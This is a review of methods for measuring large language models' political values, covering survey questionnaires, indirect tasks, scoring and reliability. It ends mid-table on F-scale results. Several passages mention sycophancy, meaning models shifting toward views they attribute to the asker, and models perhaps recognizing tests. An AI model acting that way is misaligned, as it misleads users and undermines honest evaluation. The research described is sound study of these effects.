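# Direct and indirect ways of measuring an AI system's political values

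## Direct and indirect questions about a model's politics

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model's political values are the stances and priorities on political matters that its outputs consistently express. The term does not imply that the model believes anything. Researchers measure these values directly, by asking the model for its own position, or indirectly, by giving it some other task and inferring the values from its response. They usually take the direct questions from opinion surveys. Indirect tasks include writing essays, responding to invented situations and naming an admirable person.

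Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, trace most research on models' political values to worries about real applications, such as a slanted model that subtly influences society because millions of people rely on it. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, a set of tests for authoritarian tendencies, worry in particular about text that makes deference to authority look normal. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2024) also point out in *PRISM* that the European Union's AI Act adds legal pressure to audit models, and that an organisation building a service on someone else's model has to answer for what the service produces.

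According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), people in public debate often take a measured left lean as evidence that developers have embedded their own preferences. That conclusion goes well beyond the scored answers, and anyone drawing it would first need to show that the scores reflect something stable about the model.

### What "values" can mean for a language model

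Developers build a model in two stages, which Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to models. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in books, articles and websites. The resulting base model can continue a party manifesto or an angry letter to the editor. In post-training, developers adjust the base model with smaller sets of examples and human feedback so that it follows instructions and acts as an assistant. Political leanings could come from the mix of text used in pre-training or from the answers that developers and raters prefer in post-training.

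When Ye and colleagues apply "values" or any other psychological term to a model, they mean a systematic pattern of responses, whatever does or does not underlie it. This definition is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the pattern extends to everything the model writes or only to one sort of conversation.

On one view, training leaves a model with default political positions. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi define these as the positions expressed in a model's output when the prompt assigns it no role. They then assign roles, such as a left-wing authoritarian, and map how far the output moves from the default. The idea of a default fits the way many people use chatbots, without assigning a role, and it helps explain what people mean when they call one company's model more conservative than another's.

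Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a model that predicts its training text well must be able to continue in the manner of any of the people who wrote it, who hold all kinds of opinions. A chatbot's opening instructions describe a helpful assistant, so the model continues as such a character would. Each new line of the conversation narrows the range of characters that fit, but the model does not settle on one fully specified character in advance.

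Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to a player in a game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and answers questions about it, but a model doesn't choose an object in advance. It produces answers consistent with its earlier ones, so if the guesser regenerates the final reveal, the model may name a different object that fits those answers equally well. Political tests face the same difficulty, because a question about parliament, for example, may have no settled opinion to uncover. Shanahan and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of the base model. They are mainly concerned with base models, though, and the public mostly uses models that have been through post-training.

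Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, connect the two views in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then mostly interact with. On this account, a model's default political position would be a trait of the Assistant, and role instructions would bring out other characters. They are unsure how complete the account is. Anthropic's summary of the persona selection model also raises the possibility that longer post-training will make future models less like characters.

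Whether a model has a default political position matters when two measures of it conflict. If it does, at least one of the measures contains error, and averaging over many wordings should bring the researcher closer to that position. If the model instead plays many characters and none has priority, both measures can be accurate, each for the character its prompt called up, and the average depends on which prompts the researcher wrote. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards the second view and treats scores as products of an interaction. Who appears to be asking is also part of that interaction, since a model may shift towards the views it attributes to the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

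In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) hold that a model has a reliable place on an ideological scale only if it does not argue for both sides of the political spectrum. Röttger and colleagues recommend local claims, about a model in a particular use, over global ones. Their advice holds on either view. For example, someone can check the claim that a particular model, used in English with no role assigned, usually argues against rule by decree.

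### Purpose and answer format

A direct prompt asks for the model's own position, while an indirect prompt asks for something else. Either kind can call for a closed or an open response. A closed response is a choice from a fixed set of options, often a Likert scale, which is an ordered series of answers such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An open response is free text that a person or another model has to score.

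People easily run these distinctions together, because a typical direct measure is a multiple-choice questionnaire, such as the Political Compass Test, and a typical indirect one is an essay. Anyone who compares those two has changed the purpose and the format at once, and cannot tell which change produced a difference in the results. The main families of methods fall on a grid like this:

| | Closed response | Open response |
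|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | Survey items on a Likert scale; approval ratings of leaders (mixed) | The same survey items with a free-text answer; plain requests for an opinion |
| **Indirect** | List experiments; vignettes with listed actions; word-association tasks | Essays; requests for a role model; ordinary writing and advice tasks |

The least obvious combination is an indirect purpose with a closed response, as in a list experiment. The researcher shows the model a list of four harmless statements and asks only how many it agrees with. In other runs, the list includes a fifth, sensitive statement. No single answer reveals the model's view of that statement, but if the average count rises from 2.1 to 2.4, the model has endorsed it in about 30 per cent of the runs that included it. This estimate is valid only if the model counts correctly and the extra statement doesn't change its other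 answers. *Hidden Topics* (2026) applies the technique to models and explains how to compare the results with those of direct questioning. If a model endorses a sensitive statement when asked directly, the list experiment adds little, but a systematic gap between the two methods would suggest that direct questioning suppresses approval.

Refusals are another reason to use indirect measures. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi argue that developers have trained models to answer direct questions with stock disclaimers, so they ask the model for an essay and rate that instead. *POW* (2025), a follow-up with the same method, calls this task-driven elicitation.

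*Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses both closed and free-text answers and gives the case for each. Answers on a five-point scale are numbers that researchers can compare directly, but they can be skewed by acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Free text is closer to how people normally use an assistant, but it needs a scorer, usually a judge model (a language model that rates another model's text), whose mistakes affect the measurement. A closed format can be made stricter with a forced-choice prompt, which rules out neutral answers and refusals.

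Some studies combine several methods. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) uses orientation tests, policy recommendations, views of public figures and a comparison between models' language and that of American legislators. Einwiller and colleagues present the same survey statements in closed and open form. This nearly isolates the effect of format, but their open version also tells the model to reason step by step.

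Leader ratings are partly direct and partly indirect. The question "Do you approve or disapprove of this president?" asks directly for an evaluation of a person, but a researcher who wants to know the model's views on democracy has to infer them from the answer. Similarly, a model asked to choose between outcomes states a preference openly each time, but researchers can identify its political priorities only from the pattern over many choices.

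Faulborn and colleagues cite a different usage, in which bias is "direct" if the prompt names a political entity and "indirect" if it does not. In psychology, *The relationship between explicit and implicit personality* gives an example of the sense used here, in which asking people how they feel about a product is direct and observing whether they buy it again is indirect. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* warns against assuming that an indirect measure must tap a separate, implicit attitude. The same mistake is easy to make with models. An essay request is indirect because of what it asks for, which does not imply that the essay reveals a concealed belief. The model may also recognize the request as a test, since it may well have read about these tests in training.

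### One proposition, five requests

For decades, interviewers for the World Values Survey, an international opinion study, have asked people how good it would be, as a way of governing the country, to have a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections. The question is Q235 in the seventh wave, as listed in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in an international catalogue of survey data.

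Faulborn and colleagues turn the question into a Likert item, a statement that the model rates from 1 to 5 for agreement. A rating of 2, for disagreement, shows how the model responds to this wording and these options, but not whether it would help a minister draft an order dissolving parliament. As a check, they also present a reworded version and a political opposite, which says it is crucial to have a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to voters. A model that agrees with both the original and the opposite may have a habit of agreeing, or may have no position. A model can also answer closely related items differently without being inconsistent. For example, the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes, has an item that puts devoted leaders above laws and political programmes, and a model could accept it while still agreeing that parliament should vote.

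*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) has a model rate political leaders by answering 39 questions about each one, adapted from opinion polls, with four possible answers. It rescales each answer *x* as (*x* − 2.5) / 1.5, so that scores run from −1 (least favourable) to +1 (most favourable), and averages them. One question is whether the leader can get things done. Even the bitterest opponent of a president who has suspended parliament and governs by decree might say yes. A high average could therefore reflect the economy or a reputation for competence, and reveal little about the model's view of suspending parliament. Comparing the average for all authoritarian leaders with the average for all democratic ones removes some of this noise, but not any overall difference in competence or prosperity between the two groups.

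**A request for a role model.** Piedrahita and colleagues also ask "Who is a {nationality} role model?" for 222 nationalities, and have a judge model classify the political figures in the answers as democratic or authoritarian. A model that names a liberation hero who later abolished elections may value strong rule over procedure. It may equally be reporting whom the country's citizens honour, repeating the name that appears most often in its training text, or basing its choice on the liberation and not on what came after. This request is the furthest of the five from the proposition, but it has the advantage that its wording doesn't mention parliament or otherwise steer the model towards politics.

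A vignette gives the model a short situation in which it has to choose or act. Einwiller and colleagues write ten scenarios for each survey statement, with five possible actions that correspond to levels of agreement with the statement. A scenario for the statement about a strong leader might describe a flood-relief plan that is stuck in parliament and a prime minister's office that wants advice. The options would run from imposing the plan by decree to waiting for the vote. Choosing the decree shows that the model will set procedure aside in this emergency. That choice may depend mostly on the flood, so one scenario is never enough. The model might also have proposed a sixth action if the format had allowed it.

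Azzopardi and Moshfeghi would ask for an essay on the statement and have an assessor, human or AI, rate whether it agrees or disagrees, with extra labels for neutral essays and refusals. The essay shows which side the model argues when nobody has told it which to take, and a reader can inspect its reasons. But an essay in favour of the strong leader might only mean that the model treated the task as a school exercise in defending a given thesis. A researcher can bring the request closer to ordinary use by leaving out the thesis and asking, for instance, for a policy statement on a country's politics. The assessor then looks for authoritarian views that the text presents without enough criticism. If there are none, the model may reject such views, or the topic may have given it no occasion to express them.

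A model could, without contradicting itself, reject the Likert item, approve of the president, name the liberation hero, choose the decree and write an essay defending parliament. How much we can conclude from such a mix of responses depends on how good each measure is.

### Reliability, validity and correlation

A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when irrelevant details change. The strong-leader item is reliable if the model still disagrees after the researcher reverses the order of the options. Reliability alone is not enough, because a model that always picks the option labelled A will give the same answers on repeated runs without those answers reflecting any political values.

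Convergent validity is how far two measures of the same thing agree. For example, the models that accept the strong-leader item should also be the ones whose essays favour strong leaders. Predictive validity is how far a measure's scores match what models do in the tasks people actually give them. The item has predictive validity if the models that reject the strong leader are also the ones that insist on parliamentary approval when a user wants help with an emergency law. Many papers call this criterion validity (agreement with an outside standard) or ecological validity (relevance to real conditions). Ye and colleagues observe that these two often coincide for models, because the outside standard is usually behaviour in realistic use.

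To test either kind of validity, researchers often score a set of models on two measures and correlate the scores. The correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the models that score above average on one measure also score above average on the other, by similar relative amounts. It does not measure how closely the overall levels match. Suppose four models give authoritarian answers to 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of survey items, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 per cent of their essays are authoritarian. The correlation is 1, although the survey makes every model look ten times as authoritarian as its essays do. The correlation can also be low when the two methods agree. If every model rejects the strong leader in both the survey and its essays, there is almost no variation to correlate.

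Small samples are a further problem. Psychologists can correlate two tests across hundreds of people, whereas Einwiller and colleagues have 17 models, in a fairly large study of this kind. With 17 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.79. Even that range assumes that the models are independent, which successive versions from one developer are not.

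Poor reliability also pulls observed correlations towards zero. Under the standard formula, the expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If questionnaires and essays truly correlated at 0.9 and each had a reliability of 0.6, a researcher would expect to observe a correlation of about 0.54, and might wrongly conclude that the two methods measure different values.

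## Putting political questionnaires to a model

To survey a model, researchers put questionnaire items written for people into prompts, collect the answers and score them as they would a person's. Several steps in this procedure can change a model's score a lot, even though they make little difference with people.

### From a proposition to a point on a chart

The Political Compass Test is a useful example because many studies have relied on it. The website that hosts it dates from 2001. Its makers thought a single line from left to right could describe people's economic views but not their social attitudes. They cite France's National Front, which is usually called far right although its economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the Socialists'. The test therefore has two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to +10.

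Of the questionnaire's 62 propositions, 18 concern personal social values, 14 the economy and 12 wider society. The rest deal with one's country and the world, sex, and religion. For each one, the respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". There is no neutral option, so a respondent with no opinion on whether abstract art is art still has to agree or disagree.

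Röttger and colleagues give the test to a model using prompts with up to four parts: a question such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition", the proposition itself, the numbered options, and a forced-choice line such as "You have to pick one of the four options". Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, use a stricter template. It describes the task as a standardised survey for academic research and requires the model to answer with a short code in a fixed data format, with no explanation.

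The researcher also has to set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token and nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Röttger and colleagues used zero, so they could attribute changes in the answers to changes in the prompt. Sakhawat and colleagues used 0.7 and had each model take each test ten times.

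The researcher then has to match the model's reply to one of the permitted answers. If the model has written "3) Agree", a simple text search is enough. If it hasn't given a clear choice, the researcher can look up the probability it assigned to each permitted answer and take the highest, as Sakhawat and colleagues did with base models. Free-text replies need a classifier. Faulborn and colleagues tried an off-the-shelf one, found that it performed poorly, and trained it further on 1,320 answers that one of them had labelled by hand. They kept only the labels that the classifier assigned with at least 90 per cent confidence, which excluded about a third of their data. The excluded answers were probably the more hedged ones, in which case the remaining answers make the models look more decided than they were.

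The last step is scoring. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, note that the formula is not public, so researchers submit a model's answers to the website and copy down the coordinates. A simplified version with equal weights shows the principle. Suppose that a plain answer counts for one point and a "strongly" for two, with a minus sign for the left and a plus sign for the right:

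| Proposition | Model's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| "The rich are too highly taxed" | Disagree | −1 |
| "The freer the market, the freer the people" | Disagree | −1 |
| "Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold" | Disagree | +1 |
| A company's only social duty is to make profits for its shareholders (shortened) | Strongly disagree | −2 |

The total is −3 out of a possible −8, or −3.75 on a scale from −10 to +10. If a small change in the prompt turns the answer about free markets from "disagree" into "agree", the score becomes −1.25. Because there is no neutral option, switching sides on an item moves the total by at least two points. A single item matters less on the full test, but many items can flip at once.

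Faulborn and colleagues use a formula that anyone can check. For the left-wing statements, they take the share of answers that agree and subtract the share that disagree, which gives *B*(left). They do the same for the right-wing statements, and the overall score is

(*B*(right) − *B*(left)) / 2,

which runs from −1 for the left to +1 for the right. Take a model that agrees with 70 per cent of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20 per cent, and that agrees with 30 per cent of the right-wing ones and disagrees with 60 per cent. Its *B*(left) is 0.5, its *B*(right) is −0.3, and its score is −0.4. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, so acquiescence cancels out. But a model also scores zero if it is neutral about everything, or if it is far to the left on half the issues and far to the right on the others.

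### Questionnaires with a population behind them

There are no population data to compare a position on the Political Compass with. Faulborn and colleagues also object that there is little record of how its makers developed or tested the propositions, that some are loaded, and that others are unrelated to politics ("Astrology accurately explains many things"). They therefore added 27 statements from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, whose designers have documented and tested their questions. Other researchers use national election surveys or voting-advice questionnaires, which match voters with candidates and which politicians have already answered. Other online tests in the style of the Compass include 8Values, with 70 items and four axes, and SapplyValues, with 46 items and three axes.

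*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead places 43 models using a method that political scientists use for legislators. The models voted on 1,221 bills as members of the US House of Representatives, decided 1,749 Supreme Court cases as justices, and answered 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, as voters. The method places legislators who often vote together close to each other, and places a model near the legislators whose votes its answers resemble, so nobody has to decide beforehand which vote on a bill is left-wing. For the voters, the team used principal components analysis, which finds the line along which people's answers differ most. That line accounted for 32 per cent of the variation, so it leaves out much of American opinion.

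### Forced answers, paraphrases and free text

By February 2024, Röttger and colleagues had found 12 studies that gave the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them forced the model to choose an option, and some presented this as a way to bring out its true leanings. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. Only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompt. One study gave a model up to ten attempts at an item and picked an answer at random if none was valid.

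The team then gave the test to ten models of the time without forcing them to choose an option. Zephyr, an open model, and three of the four GPT versions gave no valid answers to the 62 propositions, and the fourth GPT version gave one. The Llama 2 models gave valid answers to between 6.5 and 45.2 per cent. The most compliant model, an early Mistral, gave invalid answers to about a quarter. The team read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides, but only six were refusals. A pollster would probably record a person who gave arguments for both sides as undecided, but the Compass doesn't offer that option.

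The researchers next tried four forced-choice instructions of increasing severity. The mildest was "Only answer with the label". The harshest added that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 versions gave few or no valid answers whatever the threat, while GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80 per cent of the time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the instructions included threats, and one Mistral model answered every item under all four. A published score therefore depends partly on how forcefully the prompt demands an answer, and many earlier studies had not printed their exact wording.

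The paraphrase experiment used the two models that complied best, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, and changed only the opening question, which was worded in ten ways. Mistral scored (−3.6, −5.2), with the economic score first, when asked for its "perspective" on the propositions, and (−6.0, −3.5) when asked how it "perceives" them. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) with "perceive" and (−3.2, −4.4) with "state your opinion". GPT-3.5 also agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14.

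Both shifts are about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's own chart for the 2020 election. This often-repeated comparison needs some care because it implies that the website places the two men less than three points apart on a chart 20 points wide, which is odd. It also uses the two most distant of ten wordings rather than a typical pair. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout.

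Finally, the team removed the answer options and asked the models for their opinions in ten invented settings, such as a blog post, a podcast or a panel discussion, with an instruction to take a clear stance. GPT-4 then judged whether each text agreed with the proposition, and its judgements matched human labels almost perfectly. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under most wordings of the multiple-choice question but disagreed in most of its free texts. Mistral did the same on 23. Most of these changes were towards the right on the economic axis and the libertarian end of the social one. Answers were a little more consistent across wordings in free text, where GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 propositions and Mistral on ten.

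No proposition moved from disagreement in multiple choice to agreement in free text. If free text had only added noise, some propositions should have moved in each direction. Either a habit of agreeing in multiple choice or a habit of disagreeing in free text would produce this one-way pattern, and Röttger and colleagues think the second may have played a part. In both cases, much of the difference seems to reflect response style rather than political position. The free-text prompts still asked openly for an opinion, so the experiment mostly compares two formats of direct elicitation, though it also adds a setting.

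### How much of a score belongs to the model

That study tested only models from 2023 and early 2024, and Röttger and colleagues expected that more thorough post-training might make later models steadier. Two follow-ups used the study's ten opening questions, and their results seem to contradict each other.

Kamal and colleagues tested four small open models using analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a set of scores among its possible sources. Technical settings such as temperature hardly affected the scores, but the wording of the prompt did, especially on the economic axis of the Political Compass and on every axis of 8Values.

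They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on eight datasets, four political and four politically neutral, and collected 2,693 completed tests. Fine-tuning moved the scores, but the neutral datasets did so about as often as the political ones. Mistral's scores shifted significantly on both axes after every kind of training task, with either sort of text. Kamal and colleagues remark that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae. The scores may partly reflect something other than politics, such as how readily a model agrees. Any further training may also weaken some of the effects of post-training, which are themselves political to a degree.

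Sakhawat and colleagues used seven more recent models and three tests, and found that the choice of model accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation and the wording for under 2 per cent:

| Axis | Which model | Which wording | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8Values, economic | 98.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Political Compass, economic | 96.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Political Compass, social | 94.8% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
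| SapplyValues, economic | 94.5% | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| SapplyValues, progressive | 90.1% | 1.7% | 8.2% |

The wording column counts only the shifts that all seven models share. If "perceive" pushes one model to the left and another to the right, the shifts cancel out in that column and end up in the remainder. Each model took each version only once, so nobody can separate these individual reactions from chance. Still, the wording and the remainder together come to less than 10 per cent on each of these axes.

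The percentages also depend on which models are compared. Suppose the models' scores on some axis have a standard deviation of 3 points, and rewording adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The choice of model then accounts for 9 / 9.25, or 97 per cent, of the variance. If the standard deviation between models were only 0.5, it would account for 50 per cent. One of the seven models landed on the libertarian right of the Compass and the other six on the libertarian left, which widens the spread. The result is much better evidence that Grok differs from Gemini than that one version of Gemini differs from the next.

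This largely reconciles the two studies. Kamal and colleagues looked for wording effects within one model at a time, and with hundreds of tests even a modest effect is statistically significant. Sakhawat and colleagues compared such effects with the gaps between quite different models. They also changed only the opening question of their strict template, so their figures don't measure the effect of removing the answer options. The newer models seem steadier, though not uniformly. Over ten identical runs, Claude 4 Sonnet's position on the Compass varied by less than a tenth of a point, while that of Command R, an older model, varied by about a full point.

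Researchers also commonly worry that the order of the answer options affects a model's answers. When Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the options, nearly all the models gave largely the same answers. The exception was Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest. Among the base models they tried, Mistral Nemo chose, on every item, whichever of "Support" and "Oppose" came first. Testing only one order would have made its answers look like firm views.

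Aldahoul and colleagues also rephrased the instruction to answer as an American voter, or dropped it. Agreement with the original answers averaged a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They call the positions essentially invariant, which slightly overstates the result. For a model that supports half the items, a kappa of 0.7 means that about 15 answers in 100 have changed. That may be good enough for an average over 92 questions, but not for a claim about the model's view on a single issue such as abortion. Asking the models to answer "as an LLM" disrupted the answers more, and several models then declined to take any position.

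### Where the questionnaires disagree

A model can answer one questionnaire consistently and still get a different result on another. Faulborn and colleagues tested this on 11 models, using 89 statements in three versions (the original, a paraphrase and a political opposite), with ten opening lines and three runs, for a total of 88,110 responses. No model came out clearly on the right, but the Compass put GPT-3.5 further to the left than the World Values Survey items did, and it exaggerated the cultural leanings of several other models. The two instruments ranked the models similarly but not identically, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71 on economic issues and 0.6 on cultural ones. A tau of 0.6 means that the instruments put two randomly chosen models in the same left-right order roughly four times out of five.

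They illustrate the problem with GPT-3.5, which agreed with a Compass item that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, and also with a survey item that government should do more to provide for everyone. They count these as opposite responses. But many voters would agree with both, so the example may show more about how much a questionnaire's result depends on which of the two items it includes than about the model's inconsistency.

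Base models were far less stable. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left under the instruction "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and far right under "Please respond to the provided statement". The base models averaged near zero across all the wordings, but for models like this one, that average reflects left and right scores cancelling out rather than a centrist position.

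Sakhawat and colleagues compared the Compass with 8Values and SapplyValues. The economic axes agreed very well, with correlations above 0.9. The social axis of the Compass had a correlation of only 0.03 with the authority axis of SapplyValues, and one of 0.64 to 0.72, depending on the calculation, with its axis for cultural progressivism. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most libertarian social score of the 26 models on the Compass, −7.8, and yet came out slightly on the authoritarian side of SapplyValues. (The correlations look firmer than they are. The published p-values are too small for 26 independent models, so the calculation must have counted repeated tests of the same model as separate cases.)

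The label on the Political Compass's vertical axis can seriously mislead readers. A model that agrees with gay adoption and legal pornography will score as "libertarian", but that score may reveal little about whether it would agree that a president should obey the courts. Researchers who want to measure that need items that address it, such as the strong-leader item or those of the F-scale.

A model's apparent political position also depends on the comparison group. In Aldahoul and colleagues' two-dimensional map of Congress, most models fell between the parties on the main partisan axis and on the liberal side of a second axis concerning civil rights. Among Supreme Court justices, all the models fell to the left of the moderate conservatives. Among ordinary voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and some, such as GPT-4o, were more liberal than the average strong Democrat.

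Even the order of the models changed. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when voting on bills and among the most liberal when answering as a voter, while Phi 3.5 MoE did the reverse. This is probably because the politics of a survey question on gun control are obvious, while those of a bill are often unclear from its title. On Supreme Court cases, the models sided with the Republican and the Democratic appointees about equally often. Random guessing would give much the same result, so a model that guesses will look moderate.

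### Averages and the answers underneath them

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that models seem moderate because their strong positions offset each other. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. The average of these answers would fall somewhere in between, which would mislead a user who wanted to discuss either immigration or the police. Political scientists have long debated the same question about moderate voters, who may hold middling views on everything, no views at all, or a mixture of strong ones.

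The general claim is less well supported than this example. When the team compared each model's position on each issue with those of partisan voters, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's and only about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's, so the models leaned mostly in one direction. They were also fairly consistent. The team coded every conservative answer as +1 and every liberal one as −1 and took the variance, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a respondent who always takes the same side. Models averaged 0.60, strong partisans 0.61, and the median voter 0.79. A variance of 0.60 corresponds to about 82 per cent of answers on one side, and 0.79 to about 73 per cent. On survey questions, then, the typical model resembles a committed partisan more than a moderate with mixed views. An average score should still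 come with the results for each issue.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found a related problem with comparing models to whole countries. Libovický asked four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey, rescaled every answer to between 0 and 1, and averaged the squared differences between a model's answers and a country's. By this measure the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran, the most distant pair in the study, are 0.069 apart.

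Libovický measured how far a Mistral model's answers were from those of the American public. When the model had to reason before answering and many random samples were drawn, the distance was 0.022, about as small as the gap between two Western countries. With the same prompt but the most probable token chosen every time, the distance was 0.188. On a ten-point question, these distances correspond to being off by about 1.3 and 3.9 points. Two researchers following common practice could therefore have reached conflicting conclusions, one that Mistral answers like Americans and the other that its answers are further from Americans' than Iranians' are. Libovický recommends at least 100 samples per question, while most earlier studies took between one and ten.

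A model can match the average answer to question after question without resembling any actual public, because people's opinions are also correlated. Someone who wants more religion in public life, for example, is more likely to think that mothers of small children should stay at home. Libovický calculated how strongly each pair of answers correlates, for people and for models, and measured how far apart the two patterns were. Human populations differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral, in the set-up that closely matched American averages, differed from Americans by 1.62 because its answers correlated too strongly with one another. The model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation and could see its earlier replies, which may explain part of this.

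### Adding a politician's answers to the prompt

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, try to make a model's answers more stable by giving it more context. To illustrate the instability, they show that a small Llama model switches from no to yes when they paraphrase the statement that state security measures are no threat to the innocent. In their method, the prompt first lists 60 other questions from a voting-advice service with one Swiss politician's answers, and the model then predicts that politician's answer to the test statement. They repeat this for 192 members of the Swiss parliament and define bias as the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who said yes. If 60 per cent of them agreed and the model's average is 45 per cent, the bias is −15 points.

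The bias scores became steadier across 50 paraphrases of each statement. Their variability fell from 30.1 points to 11.5 for the largest Llama model, and from 23.3 to 16.2 for the smallest tuned Llama. But when the team replaced the politicians' answers with random ones, the small model's variability still fell to 16.5, so most of its improvement came from seeing 60 examples of a yes-or-no answer. Only the larger models gained much from the real answers. With random ones, the largest model's variability fell only to 19.9.

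The more awkward difficulty is that the method measures bias in a model's predictions of politicians' answers, rather than the default position that an ordinary questionnaire is meant to find. A model that predicts politicians accurately will usually show little bias, whatever it would answer if asked directly. The largest Llama was right 88.8 per cent of the time and had an average bias of only 5 points. The base version of OLMo answered no to everything, and so appeared heavily biased against every statement, left or right. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a low score may still be biased without the context, and they defend a notion of bias that depends on context. Their method suits someone who wants to use a model to simulate respondents, or to compare a base model with its tuned version, since base models rarely answer a bare question with yes or no.

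### What questionnaires are good for

Despite these problems, researchers have good reasons to keep using surveys. They are very cheap: a complete run of the Compass takes 62 short answers, and anyone with access to a model can do it in an afternoon. The items are public, so a second team can repeat the test on the same model or on next year's. Closed answers can be scored without a judge model. No other method comes with replies from 60,000 voters to the same questions, which let researchers say where a "left-leaning" model would stand among Americans.

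Comparisons between models also tend to be more consistent across methods than a single model's coordinates. Faulborn and colleagues, Aldahoul and colleagues, and Sakhawat and colleagues used different items, prompts and scoring, and all three found that tuned models mostly lean further left on economics or overall than their base versions. Sakhawat and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B moved from −0.5 to −4.2 on the economic axis of the Compass after tuning. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Falcon, Llama and Qwen all moved from around the centre towards the average strong Democrat. The results of Haller and colleagues are the partial exception, because tuning sometimes reversed a bias in their prediction task but didn't shift models in a consistent political direction.

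Relative positions are robust only up to a point, as GLM 5 Turbo shows, and they are most robust on economic questions whose political meaning is plain. Within those limits, a developer can learn a lot about whether an update has shifted a model by using a fixed questionnaire with several wordings, reversed items, both option orders and a count of invalid answers. But the developer can't infer from the results how the model will handle other work. Sakhawat and colleagues, for instance, found no significant link between their models' test scores and the models' errors in judging the slant of news articles.

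## Rating leaders and naming role models

Questionnaires ask about policies and principles, but people also show their politics through whom they admire. Someone who praises Augusto Pinochet, the Chilean dictator, probably cares more about order than about elections, even if they never mention either. Researchers apply the same reasoning to models by treating an exemplar, a person whom a model names or rates as admirable, as a sign of its values. A request about a person can avoid the political terms that make many chatbots cautious, and a model's training text links every well-known politician with many opinions.

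An early study, *CommunityLM* (2022), suggests that ratings of people carry political information. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a tiny model by today's standards, on tweets from Democratic and Republican communities. Each copy wrote tweets about 16 public figures, and the researchers scored how favourable the tweets were. Each copy's tweets about the other party's politicians scored poorly. But both copies' tweets about Andrew Yang scored highly, although he had run for the Democratic presidential nomination. The researchers put this down to Twitter's unrepresentative users.

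Yang's score shows the main difficulty with exemplars, which is that nobody stands for only one thing. Fidel Castro, for example, stands for both one-party rule and free health care, and he is famous regardless of what people think of either.

### The F-scale in English and Mandarin

In May 2025, Piedrahita and colleagues tested eight models in English and Mandarin. Each model was given the same three measures, so the results can be compared across measures. One is a conventional questionnaire. In the other two, the model rates leaders and names role models. Five of the models are American, two are Chinese and one is French, and all have since had successors.

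The questionnaire is the F-scale, a 1950 test of authoritarian attitudes. Its 30 statements include "An insult to our honor should always be punished" and one that divides people into the weak and the strong. The models rated each statement three times from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly), and the score is the average of these ratings. The table shows the scores beside the results of the role-model question.

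| Model | F-scale, English | F-scale, Mandarin | Authoritarian share of political role models, English | Same share, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.89 | 2.17 | 36.0% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.03 | 2.26 | 35.2% | 41.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 2.04 | 2.98 | 42.9% | 37.7% |
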